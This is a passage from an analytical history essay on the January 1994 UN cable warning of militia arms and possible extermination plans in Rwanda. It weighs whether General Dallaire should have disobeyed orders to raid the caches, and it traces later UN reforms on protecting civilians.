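The cable can prove only part of that thesis. It is good evidence that by January 1994 the militia had trained men and army rifles, and that one of its organisers, Turatsinze, feared they would be used to exterminate Tutsi. Because he only suspected this, the cable cannot show that anyone had decided on extermination.

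Extremists who regarded Tutsi civilians as the RPF's accomplices could both arm a militia for war and expect it to kill those civilians once the war began. This account fits the evidence better than either a fixed plan with a date or a purely military build-up, though it is less useful to a prosecutor, who has to prove that particular people agreed to commit genocide.

### The claim that he was an RPF agent

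Several witnesses at the ICTR speculated that Turatsinze was an RPF agent who had infiltrated the Interahamwe. Dobbs found no reliable evidence for this. But the RPF learned very quickly that UNAMIR had a source in the militia, and may have offered him protection. He may also have been in contact with the RPF in January, without Dallaire's knowledge.

His later enlistment in the RPF proves little, because he joined only after the UN had refused to protect him. Relatives in the movement could offer him refuge when Belgium, France and the United States would not.

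Even if he was an RPF agent, his information could still have been true. The RPF would have gained from the exposure of the MRND's weapons whether or not it had arranged it. His allegiance matters most for the claims nobody could check, since an agent would have had a motive to describe a list of suspected rebels as a list of all Tutsi.

### The claim that the cable was forged

Christopher Black, a defence lawyer at the ICTR, has argued that the cable is a fabrication. The replies in the UN files make this very hard to believe. On 10 and 11 January Headquarters forbade a reconnaissance and a raid and refused to protect an informant, which makes no sense unless someone had just proposed these things. Booh Booh's cable of 11 January describes the same informant and the same operation, and the French embassy reported the story to Paris the next day. *Annexe 46* records Dallaire testifying that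 he sent the cable and received an answer very quickly. Riza took responsibility for the reply, although he had every reason to expose a forgery.

A narrower suspicion is that the cable was real but somebody later added the passage about extermination. The replies don't rule this out, because the order of 11 January did not mention registration or extermination. Booh Booh also testified that he had never heard of the claim about killing a thousand Tutsi in 20 minutes.

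Other evidence supports the passage. Booh Booh's own cable of 11 January quoted Twagiramungu's certainty that the informant "wants out of all these killings and disruption", so killings were part of the account from the beginning. Claeys, who was at the meeting, independently remembered Turatsinze describing the registration and his suspicion about its purpose. When Frontline questioned Riza about the warning in 1999, he defended his reading of it and did not dispute receiving it. Booh Booh had not attended the meeting and the cable was not addressed to him, so his testimony is weak evidence against theirs.

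### What the evidence supported in January 1994

A reader without hindsight would have had to judge the informant's claims separately, because the evidence for some was much stronger than for others.

| Claim | Other evidence by mid-January 1994 | ICTR finding, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| The militia was receiving military training | Captain Deme, a UNAMIR officer, had heard this from other sources in December | Proved |
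| The army had supplied rifles, some of them hidden | Deme saw about 50 rifles in the MRND's headquarters on 12 January | Proved |
| 1,700 men had completed the training | None | No finding on the number |
| The militia was registering all Tutsi in Kigali | None; the informant never showed the lists | Not proved |
| The purpose was extermination | Earlier massacres of Tutsi and the officers' letter made it plausible | Not proved |

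The evidence for the rifles was more limited than summaries of the two inspections suggest, because the judgment describes only one sighting, by Deme. Claeys testified that on 13 January the informant took the officers to the back of a bar and a septic area, where they saw no weapons. Fifty military rifles in a political party's offices were still a serious violation, and they were where Turatsinze had said they would be.

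The informant, Turatsinze, was not the only person to report the training. On 9 January the foreign minister, Gasana, publicly accused the MRND of training the Interahamwe to kill members of opposition parties. His accusation may have come from Turatsinze, because Gasana belonged to Twagiramungu's wing of the MDR and Turatsinze's go-between, Ntazinda, worked at the foreign ministry. Deme's December sources were better corroboration because UNAMIR had heard from them before it met Turatsinze.

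By 14 January a careful officer in Kigali could have been nearly certain that the militia had army rifles in the city, and fairly confident that the army was training its members. The claim about registration was perhaps as likely to be true as false, since the informant would have compiled the register himself but also wanted asylum. The officer could not have concluded that extermination was the most likely explanation, because preparation for war explained the same facts and both sides were visibly getting ready to fight.

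But the officer could not have dismissed the possibility of extermination either, given Ndiaye's findings and Lieutenant Nees's report of the November meeting. Even if the militia was preparing mainly for war, Tutsi civilians in Kigali would have been in great danger once the fighting began.

Officials in New York had less evidence. They had Ndiaye's report, if they had read it, and the information behind Jonah's December warning to Habyarimana, but they may not have known about Deme's sources or the rifles he saw. On the evening of 10 January, they could reasonably have believed only that an apparent insider had made a detailed and plausible accusation that UNAMIR could partly check within a day.

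Nobody in either city could have foreseen the scale of the genocide from this evidence, because Turatsinze's warning concerned only Kigali.

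## Acting without permission: the arguments, and what UN rules now allow

By mid-January 1994 Dallaire had good evidence that the militia was hiding army rifles and weaker evidence of what it meant to do with them. He had also been ordered not to raid the caches. More generally, a subordinate has evidence that somebody is going to do grave harm, but he cannot be sure he is right, and his superiors forbid the action he thinks necessary.

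The case is hard because Dallaire did not know that a genocide was coming or that a raid would prevent it. If he had known both, hardly anyone would now say that he should have obeyed.

### The case for raiding anyway

An argument that Dallaire should have raided the cache in spite of the order needs four premises:

- He had enough evidence to act on.
- He could reasonably claim that the mandate allowed the raid.
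- The raid was likely to do more good than harm.
- He had no better way of getting the weapons seized.

How much evidence a commander needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If ignoring a true warning is ten times as bad as acting on a false one, he should act when he thinks the warning has more than a one-in-eleven chance of being true. The informant's story easily met that standard. But a ratio of ten to one is hard to justify for this raid. Only the deaths that the raid itself would have prevented count in its favour, and losing one cache would very probably not have stopped the organisers. The raid could also have led to the deaths of peacekeepers and an early Belgian withdrawal.

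The evidence was also weakest when the raid was most likely to succeed. UNAMIR first saw any of the rifles on the evening of 12 January, a few hours after it had lost the advantage of surprise by meeting with Habyarimana.

The claim to authority was reasonable until Headquarters answered. After that, the dispute was about who had the right to interpret resolution 872, and a Force Commander did not have that right. Colin Keating, who had helped to negotiate the resolution for New Zealand, told the Hague conference that in April 1994 he had relied on its words about Kigali to argue that Dallaire could use force to protect civilians. He called those words a "slim reed", according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Inside the UN Security Council, April*. They gave even less support for a raid that Headquarters had forbidden than for defending people already in the UN's care.

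Dallaire also faced opposition inside the mission. He told the conference that UNAMIR knew of more than 30 arms caches, all on the government's side. When Booh Booh saw this on a map, he countermanded Dallaire's orders to search for the weapons. "I could not order troops to carry out arms confiscations," Dallaire said, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. He did not date the episode, and it is hard to reconcile with the February cables, in which Booh Booh himself asked for searches.

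An unauthorised raid would have done less good than an authorised one. Any lasting effect depended on further raids, but Headquarters would probably have disowned the first raid, forbidden more and perhaps replaced Dallaire. The militia's leaders would have lost some rifles but learned that Headquarters opposed seizing them.

The premise that Dallaire had no better channel was weak in January. Headquarters had invited objections to its guidance, but Booh Booh had welcomed the guidance. Riza said in The Hague that his department might have acted differently if Booh Booh or Dallaire had written back that the warning was serious and New York's questions were irrelevant. Riza had an obvious interest in believing this, and Headquarters refused two firmer requests in February. By the second refusal, on 16 February, Dallaire could fairly say he had exhausted the normal channels. But by then the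 informant had gone, and the party had had five weeks to move its weapons.

The four premises therefore never all held at once. Disobeying the 10 January order from Headquarters that forbade reconnaissance would have been much easier to defend, because reconnaissance would have put few soldiers at risk and could have shown whether the cache existed.

### The case for obeying

A raid would have upset headquarters' own plan, which was to warn the government. In Frontline's *Ghosts of Rwanda*, Annan explained that telling a government that outsiders know what is going on, and will deal with it harshly, can be "a very good deterrent". The plan failed partly because nobody enforced the 48-hour deadline, but Dallaire could not have known on 11 January that his superiors would let it pass.

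He also had reason to doubt his own judgement, because he had never worked in Africa before and his mission had no intelligence staff. But Riza and his colleagues in New York had less information about Kigali than he did, so this was a weaker reason to defer to them than it seems. They knew more about what the Security Council would tolerate, which mattered for the mission's survival but didn't help them judge whether the informant was telling the truth.

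The risk to other people is a more serious objection. A private soldier can disobey alone, but a commander has to use his troops. Dallaire would have had to send Belgian soldiers into danger. Belgium had lent them for the UN mandate, and the UN had just told him that the raids fell outside it. He could have told them about the order and asked for volunteers, but the Belgian government would very likely have heard about it before dawn.

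Had Dallaire disobeyed his superiors, he would still have had to demand obedience from his own officers, and some of his units were already difficult to command. Tripodi recounts that when Colonel Nazrul Islam arrived in January to lead the Bangladeshi contingent, he told Marchal that he would want his orders in writing. Lieutenant Colonel Leroy, who commanded the Belgian battalion, kept his men patrolling with rifles in their hands although Marchal wanted them to look less threatening. On 7 April, according to Human Rights Watch, Bangladeshi troops refused to open the gate of their stadium to Belgian soldiers trapped outside.

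A raid would also have damaged what trust remained between Kigali and New York. The New York Review of Books writes that people dismissed Dallaire as a "loose cannon", and an unauthorised operation would have seemed to prove them right. Officials might then have discounted all his later reports. But they did not listen to him much even though he obeyed. The political scientist Michael Barnett told the Hague conference that Dallaire had sent fairly clear requests for reinforcements in April, and that there was no record of the Secretariat passing them to the Council as clearly.

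The most general objection is that if commanders could act on their own reading of their orders, it would be hard to let some exceed those orders without letting others do less than they required. Dallaire's reading favoured taking a risk to protect civilians, while Nazrul Islam's favoured staying out of danger. In late February, Nazrul Islam resisted providing security for the funeral procession of the murdered minister Félicien Gatabazi.

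But this objection is too broad if it applies to every departure from the rules. In December 1993 Marchal was responsible for escorting the RPF's battalion to Kigali along a road well suited to ambushes. Under the rules of engagement, his men needed his permission to fire their machine guns and Dallaire's to fire anything heavier. Marchal thought that asking would take too long, so he authorised his battalion commanders to fire without restriction if attacked. The convoy arrived safely, and he later wrote that he knew this authorisation broke the rules and accepted responsibility for it.

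Marchal's decision was defensive and covered one operation, and no superior had considered and rejected it. The objection is much stronger against an offensive operation that Headquarters had examined and refused.

### Why officials thought caution was right

In *Eyewitness to a Genocide*, Barnett, who worked at the US mission to the UN in 1993 and 1994, argues that the officials in New York made reasoned choices and had moral grounds for them, and that many believed they were doing the right thing. He had some insight into their thinking because he had at first opposed intervention himself, as Publishers Weekly's *EYEWITNESS TO A GENOCIDE* notes. If he is right, disobedience is harder to defend than if the officials had been merely lazy or cynical.

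The Strategy Bridge's *The Twilight Between Knowing and Not Knowing*, which draws on Barnett's book, describes how this worked in the peacekeeping department, where about 200 people oversaw some 70,000 in the field. The staff thought their experience of other missions had taught them how to interpret alarming cables. After Somalia, they believed the UN could not risk another disaster, so they considered what a failed operation would do to the organisation more often than whom a successful one might save.

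This reasoning has a moral basis, because many people in other countries would have suffered if governments had abandoned UN peacekeeping. Its weakness is that officials weighed some risks much more carefully than others. They could easily picture dead peacekeepers and an angry American Congress. The danger to Tutsi in Kigali was less familiar to them, and they had stopped Dallaire from finding out how great it was.

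Barnett concludes that the UN's culture changed what well-meaning people thought they owed to others, and that the organisation bears some moral responsibility for the genocide. If he is right, sincerely believing that one is right cannot be enough to justify disobedience, because Riza and his colleagues also sincerely believed they were right.

### Disobedience in military ethics

Military law gives little guidance on whether Dallaire should have acted without permission. Since the Nuremberg trials, it has been widely accepted that soldiers must refuse manifestly criminal orders, but Headquarters' order not to raid the arms caches did not require Dallaire to commit a crime. The Genocide Convention requires states to prevent genocide. The International Court of Justice held in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia, that this duty begins when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious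 risk of genocide. But the duty falls on states, and it gave an individual officer no power to conduct a raid.

Writers on military ethics disagree about how far conscience can justify disobeying an order. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington treated obedience as the supreme military virtue and allowed very few exceptions. Michael Walzer argued in an early 1980s essay that officers are responsible to their superiors and for their soldiers, but also to the civilians whose lives their actions affect. On Walzer's view, Dallaire had an obligation to the people of Kigali that an order could not cancel, though this does not settle how much risk he could impose on his troops to meet it.

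Andrew Milburn, an American Marine officer, went further in a 2010 article on dissent. He argued that an officer must sometimes disobey a lawful order if it is likely to do serious harm to the country, the armed forces or the officer's own troops. Critics usually reply that officers would then be choosing which lawful orders to follow. This objection is strongest when officers oppose an elected government's policy. It is somewhat weaker in Dallaire's case, because the Council had not considered the raid and officials were interpreting its words on its behalf.

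Many armies allow a more modest kind of independence called mission command, in which a superior explains the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. Rodolfo Sganga, an Italian general who wrote the foreword to Tripodi's book, says he expected his subordinates to depart from his orders if necessary, as long as they still pursued his intent. He thinks this approach, and the trust it requires, were probably missing in Rwanda.

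Mission command would not have justified the raid, though. Headquarters had made clear that its intent was above all to avoid anything that might lead to the use of force. Dallaire could have claimed that the raid served the Council's purpose of a secure Kigali, but not that it served the intent of the officials who directed him.

### What Dallaire did instead

Dallaire obeyed, and later told the ICTR that he had received "clear orders" and had become "quite angry", The Washington Times reported. He had a demanding idea of duty. As a platoon commander in 1970, during a campaign of bombings and kidnappings by Quebec separatists, he guarded the province's parliament with orders to fire on a crowd if nothing else would stop it. In a 2002 interview that appears in Maisonneuve's *A Good Man in Hell*, he told the broadcaster Ted Koppel that soldiers' relatives might have been in the crowd, and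 that every day he had to make sure he would still give the order.

Dallaire still had several options short of a raid. One was to keep protesting, which he did more persistently than anyone else in the mission. Only the Special Representative was supposed to sign faxes leaving the mission, but Dallaire wrote directly to Baril, which he said in The Hague had been "not illegal, but inappropriate". He did it because he believed Booh Booh was sending New York a less alarming version of events. Headquarters therefore received two different accounts from Kigali, and Dallaire came to think that officials trusted his less because he did not know Africa.

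He also used what little permission he had. Twenty years later he recalled that Headquarters had allowed him, on 3 or 4 February, to support weapons searches "at arm's length". The gendarmes would enter the buildings with UN civilian police while his troops held the outer cordon. UNAMIR managed only a couple of these operations. Even when it briefed the gendarmes just three hours beforehand, the news leaked and the weapons were gone by the time the search began. The permission he remembered was broader than that in the cable of 3 February, which limited UNAMIR to monitoring. Still, the failed searches show why he had wanted to act alone and by surprise.

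Dallaire could also go to governments, especially those on the Security Council. Apart from the embassy briefings that New York had ordered, he spoke bluntly in February to Willy Claes, the Belgian foreign minister, and he also spoke to the British ambassador in Uganda. He admitted in The Hague that perhaps he should have told other ambassadors about the caches.

It is hard to know what sharing the warning more widely would have achieved. Prudence Bushnell of the State Department said that she had never seen a cable about it and would have acted if she had. Dobbs then produced an American cable of 12 January about Booh-Booh's briefing, which had been copied to her bureau. Barnett thought that if the Council had received the UNAMIR cable, the United States would have led a move to close the mission. Riza said this possibility had not been a major consideration in New York. It was still a real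 risk for anyone who went around the Secretariat.

Dallaire could have gone to the press. In January this might have exposed the informant, whose identity UNAMIR had promised to protect, and few foreign journalists were in Rwanda. By late February the informant had left, so the concern about exposing him was weaker. Publicity sometimes influenced the extremists. After Rwandan troops stopped a Red Cross ambulance in April and killed six patients, Philippe Gaillard, who led the Red Cross in Rwanda, told the world's media. The embarrassed government then gave his staff safe passage. Gaillard had first consulted his headquarters in Geneva, where a colleague suggested going public. Dallaire had no such support in January, but once the genocide began he brought in 30 or 40 reporters at a time, fed and protected them, and had his troops carry their stories through the lines.

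He did not resign either. When Koppel asked about it, he said he would have been abandoning his troops in a "morass", without proper food, equipment or contracts, and that New York would not have changed course. The first reason is good, but the second is less certain, because a general who resigned and said publicly that the UN had suppressed a warning of extermination would have been hard to ignore, at least in Belgium and Canada.

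Ahmedou Ould Abdallah, the UN's Special Representative in neighbouring Burundi in 1994, took a stricter view in The Hague, saying "either you take responsibility or you resign." On the night a plane crash killed Habyarimana and Burundi's president, he helped Burundi's army chief and the speaker of its parliament to calm the country, and told New York afterwards. In his experience, the bureaucracy generally followed a representative who acted decisively. But he headed his mission, he was persuading people rather than sending troops against them, and nobody had forbidden him to act. Booh Booh, as the head of UNAMIR, was better placed than Dallaire to follow this advice.

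Dallaire has said more about failing to persuade his superiors than about obeying them. In his memoir, *Shake Hands with the Devil*, he writes that his failure to get New York to act on the informant's report "still haunts me" (quoted in Orwell Today's *THE INFORMER & TEN BELGIANS*). Walter Dorn, reviewing the memoir, thinks the refusal to let Dallaire take preventive action was probably his greatest disappointment.

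He has been less certain about what he should have done. He told Koppel that UNAMIR "could have wrested the initiative from the extremists". He also wondered whether he should have thrown his commission down in front of Annan or Boutros-Ghali, and whether he should have opened fire in April. He said he didn't open fire because the UN force would have become a third army in the war, and it had ammunition for no more than half an hour of fighting.

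### Three officers who did not do as they were told

Dallaire did refuse an instruction in April. According to *Ghosts of Rwanda*, the UN told him to start closing the mission while the United States was demanding a complete withdrawal. He consulted his deputy, Henry Anyidoho, who said they had not failed and should stay, and that the Ghanaian troops would stay with them. Dallaire says he then told UN headquarters in New York "to go to hell".

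The Security Council had not yet decided the force's future, so popular accounts that describe this as a refusal to obey the Council are wrong. David Scheffer, a former American official, pointed out in The Hague that on 14 and 15 April Boutros-Ghali's advisers were saying he did not want to withdraw everyone and was considering a force of either 2,000 or 200. On 21 April the Council voted to keep 270 troops, but Dallaire ended up with about 450.

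He was also sheltering people before he had clear authority to do so. Two weeks into the genocide, he said, UNAMIR was protecting about 20,000 people while he was still negotiating with New York for permission to protect anybody. Riza later told Frontline that UNAMIR had never needed that permission.

The same disagreement affects how one describes Captain Mbaye Diagne, an unarmed Senegalese military observer in UNAMIR. After soldiers killed the prime minister on 7 April, he hid her children in a closet on his own initiative, according to PBS. He kept rescuing people in Kigali until a mortar shell killed him on 31 May, as UN News' *Family of UN peacekeeper who saved hundreds of lives in Rwanda* (2016) recounts. Frontline's *memories of captain mbaye diagne* describes him as ignoring orders from headquarters to remain neutral. If Riza was right about the rules, Diagne did not need to break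 any to save people, though many of his fellow peacekeepers believed otherwise.

The number of people Diagne saved is uncertain. The World (2014) gives an estimate of 600, and the African Studies Centre Leiden's *Mbaye Diagne* mentions estimates of more than 1,000. But Babacar Faye, a retired Senegalese general who served with him, told The New Times that the Senegalese contingent had secretly rescued nearly 600 people, so the lower estimate may include people rescued by other Senegalese peacekeepers. In 2014 the UN created a medal for exceptional courage in Diagne's name. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, presented it to his family two years later and praised him because he "did not ignore his conscience", according to ADF's *He acted from his heart*.

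Captain Lawrence Rockwood was received very differently. He was a counterintelligence officer with the American force that entered Haiti in September 1994 and had read reports of abuses in the country's prisons. President Clinton had cited the regime's brutality as a reason for intervening, but Rockwood's superiors gave priority to protecting their own troops. He raised the matter with several officers and filed a complaint with the army's inspector general. On 30 September he left his post without permission, went armed to the National Penitentiary in Port-au-Prince and demanded to inspect it. He did not get a full inspection, and an American military attaché persuaded him to leave.

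A court martial convicted Rockwood in 1995 and sentenced him to dismissal from the army. He argued that international law and the president's stated aims had obliged him to act. The military appeal courts upheld his conviction, and the highest of them ruled in 1999 that he had no such legal duty.

None of these cases is a good precedent for the raid. The killing was already visible when Dallaire refused to leave and Diagne began his rescues, so neither had to rely on one man's account. Diagne mainly risked his own life. Dallaire's refusal put many others in danger, but the general who led the Ghanaians supported him, and he told New York what he was doing. Rockwood's case is the closest to Dallaire's in January 1994, because he acted on reports he could not confirm, after his superiors had declined to help. But Rockwood acted alone, whereas Dallaire would have had to take a company of soldiers.

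### Moving authority to the field

Since 1999 the Security Council and the Secretariat have tried to give commanders advance permission to act in a crisis, which would remove the need to disobey.

The change started two months before the Independent Inquiry reported. On 22 October 1999, in resolution 1270, the Council acted under Chapter VII to authorise its new mission in Sierra Leone to protect civilians "under imminent threat of physical violence", within the mission's capabilities and the areas where it was deployed. Most large missions since then have had similar mandates. When Annan accepted the Inquiry's findings in December, he linked Rwanda with Srebrenica, the Bosnian town where Serb forces killed about 8,000 men and boys in 1995 after overrunning a UN safe area. According to the United Nations, he promised that further proposals would follow.

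In 2000 a panel on UN peacekeeping, led by the former Algerian foreign minister Lakhdar Brahimi, concluded that peacekeepers who witness violence against civilians should presume they have authority to stop it, within their means. It also said the Secretariat must tell the Security Council what it needs to know, not what it wants to hear. The presumption of authority would have helped the peacekeepers in April 1994 more than it would have helped Dallaire in January, when nobody was yet attacking the people on the informant's lists.

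The UN later addressed that gap in its 2015 policy on protecting civilians, which the peacekeeping department revised in 2019 and 2023. The policy covers prevention and pre-emption as well as response. Under the 2015 text, a threat counts as imminent from the time the mission identifies it until the mission can determine that it has passed. Peacekeepers may use force, including deadly force, against anyone who threatens civilians, even the host government's own soldiers.

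Governments still had to let their troops use this authority. At a conference in Kigali in May 2015, a group of countries drew up the Kigali Principles, a set of 18 pledges on protecting civilians. Signatories promise to let their contingent commanders use force in urgent situations without first consulting their governments, and to discipline personnel who fail to protect civilians when they should. The pledges are not legally binding, and many countries that send troops have not signed them.

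The UN also overcame much of its reluctance to gather intelligence. It adopted its first policy on peacekeeping intelligence in 2017 and revised it in 2019. Missions may now collect and analyse information about threats, though not by clandestine means.

| Step | UNAMIR in January 1994 | A mission with a protection mandate now |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the informant | UNAMIR had no intelligence unit and sent his reports to Brussels | The mission has its own analysts |
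| Inspect the cache | Headquarters forbade reconnaissance | The mission can decide for itself |
| Protect the informant | Headquarters refused | The mission must avoid exposing its sources to harm, and can shelter a person under threat |
| Seize the weapons | Headquarters said this exceeded the mandate | The mission can do so if it judges that the weapons threaten civilians |
| Inform the Security Council | The Secretariat never did so formally | The Secretariat briefs the Council regularly, but no rule ensures that a particular warning reaches it |

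A commander with Dallaire's information could therefore plan the same operation without straining the mandate. He would still need the support of the head of mission, and he would have to consider how the government would react to a raid on the ruling party's headquarters, since the mission would need the government's consent for visas, fuel and freedom of movement. Not every mission has a mandate to protect civilians, and a small force sent to monitor a promising peace agreement, like the one the Council sent in 1993, might not get one.

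### How commanders have used the new authority

In March 2014 the UN's internal oversight office published the most thorough count of how missions had responded to attacks on civilians. It found 507 incidents in the Secretary-General's reports from 2010 to 2013, and missions had responded immediately to 101 of them, about one in five. Peacekeepers almost never used force, even as a last resort, partly because contingents often took instructions from their own governments as well as from the UN commander.

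Commanders in these missions often had permission to act but could not get contingents to do so, whereas Dallaire wanted to act and his headquarters stopped him. In July 2016 South Sudanese government soldiers attacked a compound in Juba, the capital, where they killed a journalist and raped aid workers. The victims called for help from a UN base about a kilometre away, but no peacekeepers came. An investigation led by Patrick Cammaert, a retired Dutch general, found that contingents had refused requests to go, and it blamed a lack of leadership in the mission. Ban dismissed the force commander, Johnson Ondieki, and Kenya withdrew its troops in protest.

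That dismissal shows that a commander can now lose his post for doing too little, whereas no one at the UN lost their post over the cable. It also gives governments a reason to be wary of supplying commanders.

Other cases are more encouraging. When war broke out in South Sudan in December 2013, the UN mission opened its gates to tens of thousands of people fleeing ethnic killings, and many of them very probably survived because it did. In 2013 the Council authorized a special brigade in eastern Congo to launch offensives against armed groups, and that year the brigade helped the Congolese army defeat the M23 rebels. Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon, in a 2013 study of African civil wars, found that armed groups killed fewer civilians where the UN had sent more troops and police. They compared missions by size, not by how often peacekeepers used force, so presence alone may explain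 much of the result.

More recent evidence is less favourable. In January 2025 the M23, fighting alongside Rwandan troops, captured Goma, the largest city in eastern Congo, although one of the UN's biggest missions had forces there and full authority to protect civilians. In October 2025 UN officials said a funding shortfall, mainly from the United States, would force them to send home about a quarter of their peacekeepers. Commanders in the affected missions keep their legal powers but have fewer soldiers to act on them.
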